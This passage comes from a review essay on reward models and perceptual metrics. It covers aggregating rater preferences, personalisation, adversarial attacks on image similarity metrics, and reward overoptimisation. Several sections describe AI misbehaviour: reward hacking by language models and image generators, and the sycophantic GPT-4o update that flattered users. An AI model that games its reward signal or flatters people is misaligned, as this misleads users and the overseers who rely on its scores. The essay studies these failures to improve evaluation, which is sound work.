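Borda counts also reward misreporting. In this second case, if the 60% falsely ranked B last, B's average share would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence a chatbot have the same incentive.

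To show how a minority can lose, the researchers imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 50 points, including it raises the average benefit by 9.2 points. But 80% of users prefer responses without it, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

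Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank answers by average benefit using comparisons alone, because even unlimited comparisons may not contain enough information. Numerical ratings could supply the missing information if a score of 80 meant the same thing to everyone. The researchers acknowledge that giving strong preferences more weight is also risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences would then have the most influence.

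Pooling works well when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, a case that resembles Thurstone's noisy observer. Under mild conditions, pooled training then ranks answers by average benefit. This assumption about noise is reasonable for many perceptual tasks but poor for judgements about the Pell Grant.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data, random pairs of answers and a model that can give each answer any score. Many preference datasets have only two answers per prompt, and with two options the Borda count is a majority vote. How a reward model combines votes across prompts depends on how the model generalises, which the result doesn't cover.

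### What raters disagree about

The harm from pooling ratings depends on why raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several raters compared each pair of chatbot replies. It counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which reply was better, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

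| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the chatbot can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
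| Mistakes in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements are about style or what the user wanted, and fairly few are about morals. A chatbot can resolve an unclear request by asking a question and can let users choose how long its answers should be, but neither would settle a dispute about safety.

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than errors. But they inferred the causes from the replies rather than asking the raters, and their own classifications agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.59). They also had no repeated items, so they could not check whether the preferences were lasting.

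In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used requests with many good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They had 25 people judge each reply or pair of replies, which gave 31,250 judgements. The raters often disagreed widely. Six leading reward models and four AI judges matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed or when the replies were of similar quality.

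Part of that drop is statistical. When the replies in a sample have similar average ratings, there is less variation to predict, so correlations fall even for a model that is just as accurate as before. The data are good evidence that people disagree about open-ended requests, but they don't show why.

### Predicting a spread of scores

One alternative to a single score is to predict how scores vary. In the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each reply. If a rater preferred reply $a$ to reply $b$, the loss is

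$$L = -\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area under the normal curve up to a point. This is Thurstone's law with no correlation, except that each reply has its own dispersion. A second version of the method predicts the probability of each of several fixed scores.

The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. The mixed training data didn't show the reward model which instructions applied. On prompts meant to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary model scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. The version with fixed scores did so 32.1% of the time when the researchers used its average score, but only 13.4% with a pessimistic score from the bottom 1% of its predicted range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%,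 compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

The gain came from caution about replies whose scores varied widely, so the method suits safety better than matters of taste. Applied to poetry, the same caution would favour poems that nobody hates. The test also mixed two sets of instructions, which may be easier to separate than two groups of people with different values.

The normal-curve loss did poorly on ordinary disagreements between people. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues used it to train a model on MultiPref, the model predicted only 53.3% of preferences correctly. They then changed the training to use ties and strengths of preference and to allow for correlation between the two replies. This raised accuracy to 66.4%, about the same as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

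They also tested how often each model could tell a strongly divided pair from one on which raters agreed, where guessing would score 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 across the two datasets, so a small gap between the scores they gave two replies did not indicate that raters were divided. The new model scored 0.62 on MultiPref, and a model that predicted the share of each rating from 1 to 5 scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These two models are useful for choosing pairs to send to more raters, but too unreliable to detect every contested reply.

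### Modelling each rater

A predicted spread shows that people disagree but not who holds which view. If the dataset identifies its raters, a developer can model each one separately. The simplest correction is for how people use the rating scale. In *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a shared reward model gives a reply the score $r$, and rater $j$'s predicted rating is

$$s_j = \alpha_j r + \beta_j$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ is larger for people who spread their ratings widely, and the offset $\beta_j$ is larger for generous raters. Estimates from only a few ratings are unreliable, so Raj moves each estimate towards the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + V)$, where $\tau^2$ is the real variance between raters and $V$ is the error variance of that rater's estimate. If the two variances are equal, the final value is halfway between the rater's own estimate and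 the average.

For 1,394 people in PRISM, the correction reduced the typical error in predicted ratings by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. For the harm ratings in PluriHarms, it reduced the error by 9.7%. Age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English explained very little of how PRISM raters used the scale. Only gender had a reliable effect, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation in offsets, so adjusting for demographic group is a poor substitute for correcting each rater's scores individually.

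The method predicted 68.3% of pairwise choices, the same share as before, because the formula is a straight line with a positive slope and so never changes which of two replies scores higher. The correction removes differences in how people use numbers but not in what they prefer.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) looked directly for differences in preference. Their reward model gives each rater a set of weights, $w_j = \bar{w} + \delta_j$, where $\bar{w}$ is the same for everyone and $\delta_j$ is specific to rater $j$. Setting every $\delta_j$ to zero shows how much the personal part contributes.

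Personal weights contributed almost nothing to accuracy. The training data came from 200 people in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The shared weights predicted new choices about 3 percentage points better than the original reward model, which scored 64.0%. Adding the personal weights changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For a new user with only five comparisons, they lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. There was no sign of a benefit on PRISM either, though that dataset has far fewer comparisons per person.

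Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method could find personal preferences by inserting artificial opposing ones into the PRISM data, which raised accuracy from 54% to about 83%. The 54% accuracy on the original data doesn't show that people want the same things, because real preferences may be weaker than the artificial ones or take a form that this reward model can't represent.

LoRe, a method for personal reward models, had appeared to be about 98% accurate. Eldagla and colleagues found that its published code left brackets and quotation marks around only the rejected replies, so the model could identify them by their punctuation. With the formatting corrected, accuracy fell to about 59%. Before believing a large gain from personalisation, a developer should check whether a model can pick the preferred reply without knowing the rater or reading the prompt.

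Asking people what they want may work better than inferring it from their choices. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models choose replies that meet a particular user's stated needs over replies that don't. Models without information about the user chose correctly 70–75% of the time, because many personal needs overlap with general good practice. A model given the user's criteria scored 98–99%. That figure is an upper limit, because the same criteria seem to determine which reply counts as correct, and a real system would first have to learn them.

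Personalised replies are also difficult to judge. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained on human ratings of such replies reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The paper suggests that the best judge of a personalised reply is the person it is for.

### Choosing a jury

A website that removes abusive comments has to make one decision about each comment for all its users. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose views decide. Its model predicts how each person in the training data would rate a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The system draws matching raters at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries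 and reports the median result.

The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for every rater. The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset would supply by default. Using these juries changed the decision on 14% of comments.

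This improvement seems to conflict with the failure of personal weights on Community Alignment. One likely reason is that the tasks differ. Some people rate every comment as more toxic than other people do. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which correcting for this, by adding a personal offset to a standard model, made its predictions for individuals far more accurate. An offset can push a comment over the threshold for removal, but it can't change which of two replies a person prefers. Personal models may therefore be more useful for decisions with a threshold than for comparisons.

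The jurors' votes are also predictions. If only a few non-binary people rated the original comments, a jury with many non-binary seats will draw on the same few people repeatedly, so a developer should check how many real raters are available to fill each seat.

### Viewers and listeners who differ

People also differ in what they perceive. About one in twelve men of European descent has some red–green colour deficiency, most people lose high-pitched hearing as they age, and trained listeners notice faults that others miss. Treating these differences as noise can produce a metric that is wrong for a whole group. For instance, it might rate two maps as very different when they look identical to a colour-blind reader.

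Perceptual differences are easier to handle because an eye or hearing test can identify them without using the rater's answers to the task. The developer can then train a separate metric for each group or recruit raters who resemble the product's users. The choice of raters also matters for the model from Li, Bampis and colleagues, which sets the average rater bias to zero. If a panel consists entirely of experts who score harshly, the model's estimates of the videos' true quality will be too low.

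*CLPIPS* (Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes its image-similarity metric as personalised. Twenty people tried to recreate target images by rewriting the prompt for an image generator, then ranked their ten attempts at each target by similarity. The researchers used the rankings to retrain a small set of weights in LPIPS. The correlation with human rankings rose from 0.432 to 0.524, and the intraclass correlation from 0.60 to 0.68.

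Despite its name, this metric is the same for all 20 people, so it adapts LPIPS to a task rather than to a person. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge this and say they haven't tested whether the new weights work on unfamiliar images.

Its gain is easier to compare with the others when expressed as the share of pairs ordered as people ordered them. If similarity follows a normal curve, rank correlations of 0.432 and 0.524 correspond to about 65% and 68% of pairs.

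| Method | What it adapts to | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues | Image rankings pooled from 20 people | About 3 points of pair accuracy |
| Eldagla and colleagues, shared weights | Reply preferences pooled from 200 people | About 3 points of pair accuracy |
| Eldagla and colleagues, personal weights | One person's reply preferences | None detected |
| Raj | One person's use of the rating scale | 9–10% less error in ratings, no change in pair accuracy |
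| Gordon and colleagues | One person's toxicity ratings | 41% less error in ratings |

The perceptual gain is about as large as the gain from fitting a reward model to a new group of raters. Both gains come from what the raters have in common. These studies do not estimate how much a separate metric for each viewer would help.

### One policy for everyone

Gordon and colleagues object that majority voting is a political choice that developers usually make without noticing. A "not toxic" label may mean only that most raters were not the target of the insult.

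A deployed classifier needs one policy, and any policy will disappoint someone. Gordon and colleagues accept this, and jury learning also ends in a single decision. But the need for one policy doesn't make the average the right one. A developer could instead follow the people most affected, protect every group from its worst outcome, or give a panel of experts the final say. Choosing a jury is as political as averaging, but other people can see the choice and dispute it.

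Some developers adopt a fixed rule for cases where raters disagree, such as refusing a request if any raters consider it unsafe, or asking a question when the request is unclear. Zhang, Wang and colleagues warn that AI judges can penalise replies that follow such rules. They examined the 50 prompts in the WildBench benchmark that their model predicted would be most divisive. For 21 of these prompts, some chatbots complied and others refused, and in all 21 cases the benchmark's AI judge preferred the reply that complied.

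Many disagreements about chatbots don't need a single policy. In the example with three answers, a developer who can ask users which group they belong to can give A to one group and C to the other, so everyone gets their favourite. A developer who has to give everyone the same answer can still choose B, but will need to ask raters how satisfied they would be with each answer as well as which they prefer.

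## Testing the trained model on new inputs and under optimisation

Accuracy on held-out comparisons measures only how well the trained model predicts judgements of items like those in its training data. When a developer trains a second model to raise the first one's scores, the second model's outputs shift towards whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything the raters judged.

Suppose a reward model badly overrates one reply in a thousand. About one held-out comparison in 500 will contain such a reply, so these errors can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if a developer generates 1,000 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, the batch has a 63% chance ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$) of containing an overrated reply, which the developer will then probably keep.

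### Small crafted changes to images

The most direct test of a perceptual metric is to search for images that fool it. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, started with the 12,227 BAPPS comparisons on which every rater chose the same patch. For each metric, they altered the patch it scored as closer to the original, trying to reverse the ranking.

The researchers attacked the metrics with several methods, including projected gradient descent (PGD) and the one-pixel attack. PGD calculates how each pixel affects the score and repeatedly nudges all the pixels in the direction that does the most damage. The researchers limited PGD's total change to 1.5% of the brightness range. The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel, and the attacker needs to see only the metric's output. The table shows how many of each metric's correct answers flipped.

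| Metric | PGD | One pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS, a learned metric of texture and structure | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS agreed with people more often than pixel error or SSIM on the unaltered patches, so its greater accuracy did not make it more robust. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were hard to see, but did not ask raters to judge the altered patches. Some single-pixel changes may have been visible, since the patches are only 64 pixels wide.

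Alterations made to fool LPIPS also fooled other metrics. The strongest combination of attacks flipped 33% of correct answers from DISTS and 12% from pixel error, although the attacks used neither metric. A second metric is therefore only a partly independent check on the first.

DreamSim is just as fragile. In *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023), small changes to the reference image reduced DreamSim's agreement with people from 96.2% to 0.9%. An attacker who controls the model's answers can push the score well below the 50% expected from guessing.

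LipSim is a metric built to resist such attacks. Its network never enlarges the difference between two inputs, so a small change to an image can move its features only a small distance. This gives each judgement a guaranteed radius:

$$R = \frac{M}{\lVert f(x_0) - f(x_1) \rVert}$$

$M$ is the gap between the two options' distances from the reference, and $f(x_0)$ and $f(x_1)$ are their features. If the gap is 0.06 and the features are 0.4 apart, no change to the reference smaller than 0.15 can reverse the answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences.

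LipSim scored 85.6% on unaltered images and 72.2% under the attack that reduced DreamSim to 0.9%. The 72.2% shows only that LipSim withstood one particular attack, because that attack had a size of 2 and LipSim's guarantee covers much smaller changes. At a size of 0.14, the best version was guaranteed to answer 66.4% of comparisons correctly.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, took a different approach with CLIP, a network that relates images to text. They searched for small changes to an image that greatly altered its features, then trained the network to keep the features close to the originals despite those changes. They tested the resulting metric with an attack that could change each colour value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives percentage agreement with people on DreamSim's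 test triplets and on BAPPS.

| Metric | DreamSim triplets | Under attack | BAPPS | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| LipSim, its most robust version here | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on DreamSim's data | 95.3 | 85.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 |

On whole images, robust CLIP loses less than a point of ordinary accuracy and gains a great deal of robustness. On BAPPS, however, under attack it still does worse than chance. BAPPS tests judgements of fine distortions, so a metric that ignored every small change probably couldn't do well on it.

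Croce and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to ordinary training. They started with a plain grey image and adjusted it to make its features match those of a photograph. The result was meaningless noise with the original CLIP and a recognisable picture with the robust version. Nobody was trying to deceive the metric, so these weaknesses matter to developers even if nobody will attack their system.

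### New distortions and new targets

A metric can also fail on ordinary images of a kind it wasn't trained on. *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2024) collected 25 datasets covering seven tasks, such as judging image quality and matching images to captions. Metrics specialised for one task did poorly on others, sometimes worse than CLIP with no special training. Metrics trained on several tasks together had the best average but still did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. *FoMo* notes that its metric may fail on artificial distortions that are uncommon in nature, because its training distortions came from an image generator.

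Optimisation can create distortions that no dataset contains. In *HoOPOE*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied holographic displays, which form images from laser light and are affected by a grainy pattern called speckle. When they optimised a hologram for CVVDP, an established metric of visible differences, the result scored more than one unit higher than an image made with their own loss function. A one-unit difference means that 75% of people should prefer the higher-scoring image, but the researchers thought that image looked worse. Runs from different starting points reached similar scores, so they attribute the mismatch to the metric being inaccurate for these images rather than to the optimisation failing.

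To give the optimiser less to exploit, the researchers used CVVDP to choose 12 weights in a much simpler loss function instead of setting millions of pixels directly. Twelve people then compared the finished images with the original. On average, they preferred images made with the new loss to those made with the next best loss 68% of the time. The study did not include images optimised directly with CVVDP, so the evidence against those images is the researchers' inspection of examples.

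How accurately a metric predicts human judgements is also a poor guide to how useful it is as a training target. *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to enlarge photographs, using six metrics as targets. One metric had random weights and came last on every benchmark of human judgements. Training on it nevertheless produced images that scored 58.0 for quality, compared with 54.4 and 42.0 for two of the trained metrics.

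Adding a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, brought all five trained metrics to scores of about 62 and left the random one at 55.7. The discriminator suppressed artefacts that the metrics had missed. All these scores came from automatic quality measures, though, so people might rank the images differently.

All these training tasks had a reference image as a fixed target, but the optimiser may still not match it. Speckle may make a perfect copy impossible, and a metric may give a flawed image almost the same score as a perfect copy. When the metric fails, though, a person can see what went wrong by comparing the output with the original, a simple check that isn't available for a reward model that scores chatbot replies.

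### How reward models fail under optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

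They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far the resulting replies had moved from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely each reply is before and after optimisation. For best-of-$n$, this is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

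$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, it gives:

| Replies sampled ($n$) | Distance ($d$) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
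| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The smaller model's score rises throughout, so a developer watching only that score would see no reason to stop. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 replies, then confirmed that it predicted results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Many developers penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that point. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

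Random error alone doesn't easily explain the fall. If the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would keep rising, at half the rate of the smaller model's score. The training labels also contained no random disagreement, because the larger model always chose the reply it scored higher. More consistent answers from raters would therefore not be enough to prevent overoptimisation.

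The study's main weakness is that no person judged the optimised replies. The gold model was itself an imperfect reward model, and it had a single fixed set of preferences, while real raters would differ in theirs.

Later work found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to win rates judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments found no explicit law for how the amount of preference data affects the curve, so a developer can't yet use those experiments to calculate how many comparisons would make a given amount of optimisation safe.

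### Reward models outside their training data

Recent tests have found reward models failing before any optimisation against them begins. In *RM-Distiller* (2026), an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model did very badly on EvalBiasBench, which tests whether superficial features mislead a judge. A model trained on a larger language model's detailed assessments did much better.

In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the cases on which two reward models disagreed most, then had a separate judge decide which model was right. This exposed systematic errors with few labels, because when two models prefer opposite replies, at least one of them must be wrong unless the replies are equally good. The method can't find mistakes that the models share.

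Reward models can also give different scores to equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) found this oversensitivity in four leading models when it tested them on questions with several correct answers. Grouping close scores together improved the balance between scoring equally good answers the same and separating good answers from bad ones.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

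On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, though each had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

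The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive results. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

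This case is harder to guard against than the failures in the 2022 experiments, because OpenAI did collect fresh human judgements of the optimised model, and those judgements were misleading. People approved of replies that OpenAI later judged to be bad for them, so collecting more votes would not have helped. An image metric trained on similarity judgements doesn't face quite this problem, since people judging a restored photograph aren't responding to flattery.

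OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements, so the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good.

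### Image generators trained on preferences

Reward models for image generators fall between these cases. An image generated from a text prompt has no original to compare it with, but viewers can still see flaws such as extra fingers or garish colours.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes training an image generator to score highly on HPSv2, a model of human preferences between images. The score kept rising while the pictures became severely over-saturated, and their quality collapsed at around step 160. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the pictures drifted towards an unnatural dark style.

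Part of the cause is a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It generates several images for a request, subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 0.801, 0.802 and 0.803. When the images are almost equally good, tiny and possibly meaningless differences therefore become strong training signals. *Pref-GRPO* replaces the separate scores with comparisons between pairs of images, and in its tests the generator kept its original style.

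*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generators trained on many different reward models produced images with visible artefacts, and that averaging several rewards reduced the problem without solving it. Adding a small model trained to detect artefacts worked better. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that a generator exploits existing rewards less when it also has to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from reference pictures.

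These repairs are possible because people can recognise an artefact and label examples of it, so they help less when a model drifts towards one style. Each glossy, high-contrast picture may be attractive, and a viewer who sees one at a time cannot tell that they all look alike. To detect the drift, a developer needs to show raters a page of outputs for different requests and ask how varied they are.

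### Whether to join two fields of research

Researchers who study translation and summarisation have built automatic measures of quality for decades and have seen many of the same failures. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that these researchers and the people who build reward models should work together. He analysed citations in up to 300 papers per field per year and found that fewer than 10% crossed from one field to the other.

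Gehrmann compared specialised metrics with general language models on two tasks. CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, chose the better of two hard Chinese translations 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. In a test of whether a summary is supported by its source article, a specialised metric reached a correlation of 0.59 with human answers, while no general language model exceeded 0.50.

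The evidence is more mixed than he suggests. CometKiwi was 12 to 18 points worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. Both experiments also compared the metrics with general language models acting as judges, so they provide little evidence about reward models trained on preferences.

His case for sharing methods is stronger. Metric researchers routinely check whether the size of a score is meaningful and have procedures for handling ties, while reward model benchmarks mostly count correct choices. He also cites work in which a reward model's weakest results predicted the quality of the final language model better than its average result did.

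Gehrmann doesn't want the fields to merge completely, because a measure stops being reliable once a developer trains on it. A developer should borrow freely from both but keep at least one measure out of training. That measure should also differ in kind from the reward model, since the attacks on LPIPS show that similar metrics can share weaknesses.

### A test procedure

The developer should save versions of the model at regular distances from the starting model and test each one with people. The test set should include typical outputs, the highest-scoring outputs and those on which two reward models disagree most. New raters should compare each output with one from the starting model, in random order and without knowing which is which. Gehrmann cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make errors harder for people to spot, so the raters need enough time and information to check facts.

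A second question format should ask about something the training comparisons didn't. For a chatbot, raters could say whether the reply contains a serious fault, such as agreeing with a false claim. For a restored photograph, they could say whether it looks the same as the original or different.

When a model gives advice, the developer should also ask users a week or so later whether it helped. The delay gives the pleasure of being flattered time to wear off, though a later answer still doesn't prove that the advice helped, since people may never learn that it was bad. OpenAI's experience is a reason to try this but doesn't show that it works.

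Here is an invented example with 500 answers in each cell:

| Version | Reward score | Preferred to starting model | Serious fault | Helpful a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 58% | 6% | 71% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 66% | 5% | 74% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 68% | 9% | 69% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 67% | 15% | 60% |

The developer should write the stopping rule before seeing any results. One reasonable rule is to stop when preference no longer rises by more than its margin of error, or when either of the other measures worsens by more than its margin. Under this rule, the developer would choose version 2, because version 3's 2-point gain in preference is within the margin of error and its 4-point rise in serious faults exceeds the margin of about 3 points. The rule should also let expert testers halt a release over a problem that none of the questions cover.

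Choosing the best of several versions by their human scores is a mild form of optimisation, so the winner's score will be slightly too high. The developer should test the chosen version again, with new prompts and new raters, before releasing it.

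## Whether methods from perception should be used for values

Forced choices, latent scales and difference thresholds began in laboratories where people compared weights, lights and sounds. Researchers have also applied these methods to moral questions for about a century, and have studied the seriousness of crimes the longest.

### Scaling the seriousness of crimes

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone arranged 19 offences, from homicide to vagrancy, in all 171 possible pairs. He asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to underline the more serious offence in each pair, and to guess if the two seemed equal. He then placed the offences on a latent scale, with vagrancy at 0 because the students judged it least serious.

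The scale summarised the students' choices well. Thurstone used it to predict that 83% would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. (Seduction was an old offence that usually meant persuading a woman into sex with a false promise of marriage.) A few other predictions were off by 8 or 9 percentage points.

The top of the scale is less clear. In the direct comparison, 56% of students called homicide worse than rape, but rape scored higher because an offence's score depends on its comparisons with all the others. Thurstone thought the data might be unreliable, which is plausible, since 56% of 266 people is hard to distinguish from an even split. But the conflict could also be real, since pooled scores such as the Borda count don't always follow the majority.

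Thurstone wanted to know how serious people judged the offences to be, and he accepted that their judgement might be "quite wrong" by some other standard. He also had to treat 266 people's answers as repeated answers from one observer, which he called a "weak point".

About 70 years later, Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the same pairs to 260 college students. The two sets of scale values had a correlation of 0.51, so the old values account for only about a quarter of the variation in the new ones, though Stone calls the similarity remarkable. Students now judged bootlegging and seduction less serious, and ranked homicide as the most serious crime. A developer who trains on moral judgements should therefore expect the data to go out of date.

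The criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang asked people for numbers instead of choices. *Modified Crime Indices for Eight Countries* (Pease, Ireson and Thorpe, 1975) explains that various groups of people gave a number to each of 141 offences for Sellin and Wolfgang's 1964 book. Sellin and Wolfgang averaged the numbers for each offence and divided by the average for stealing \$1. If stealing \$1 averages 17 and stealing \$50 averages 34, the \$50 theft scores 2, which they took to mean that people consider it twice as serious.

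They borrowed this method from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had people assign numbers to sensations such as brightness and loudness. Stevens found that equal ratios between stimuli produce equal ratios between sensations, which gives a power law:

$$\psi = k\phi^n$$

Here $\phi$ is the physical intensity, $\psi$ is the reported sensation, and $k$ and $n$ are constants. In *A metric for the social consensus*, Stevens (1966) argued that such methods can also measure social opinion.

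A much larger survey allows a rough check of that claim. In 1977, 60,000 Americans each rated 25 offences out of a list of 204, after hearing that stealing a parked bicycle counted as 10. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics published the results in 1985, again as multiples of a one-dollar theft. These are the scores for stealing property from outside a building:

| Value stolen | Score |
|---|---|
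| \$1 (the reference theft) | 1 |
| \$10 | 1.7 |
| \$100 | 3.6 |
| \$1,000 | 6.9 |
| \$10,000 | 10.9 |

Each tenfold increase in the amount stolen multiplies the seriousness score by between 1.6 and 2.1, so the power law fits fairly well, with $n$ at about 0.26. By this measure, a theft has to be about 15 times as large to seem twice as serious. People's opinions about theft are evidently orderly enough to put on a scale. However, money is a convenient case because it comes in measurable amounts, unlike most moral differences.

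### Agreement about core wrongs

The legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban made much stronger claims about moral agreement in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007). They reported that people across demographic groups and cultures share detailed intuitions about physical aggression, taking things without consent and deception in transactions.

*The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) describes a study in which people ranked 24 short crime descriptions by how much punishment the offender deserved. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.95. The paper notes that a study of brightness judgements found the same figure. Travel magazine readers who rank eight destinations typically reach about 0.52, and economists who ranked 20 economics journals reached only 0.095.

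The legal scholars Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman disputed the broader claim in *Some Realism About Punishment Naturalism* (2009), arguing that it ignores research showing deep disagreement about which acts are wrong and how wrong they are.

Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010), in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform*, replied that they had never claimed that people agree about everything. They had built the 24 descriptions only from principles they expected nearly everyone to accept, such as that harming someone on purpose is worse than doing so recklessly. In one description, a thief takes a clock radio from a car. They would expect less agreement if the thief took the ashes of the owner's father instead, because people differ over what the ashes are worth. A second study in the 2007 paper found plenty of disagreement about other offences. For example, 21.9% of participants would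 impose no criminal liability for using marijuana, and 23.4% would impose none for prostitution.

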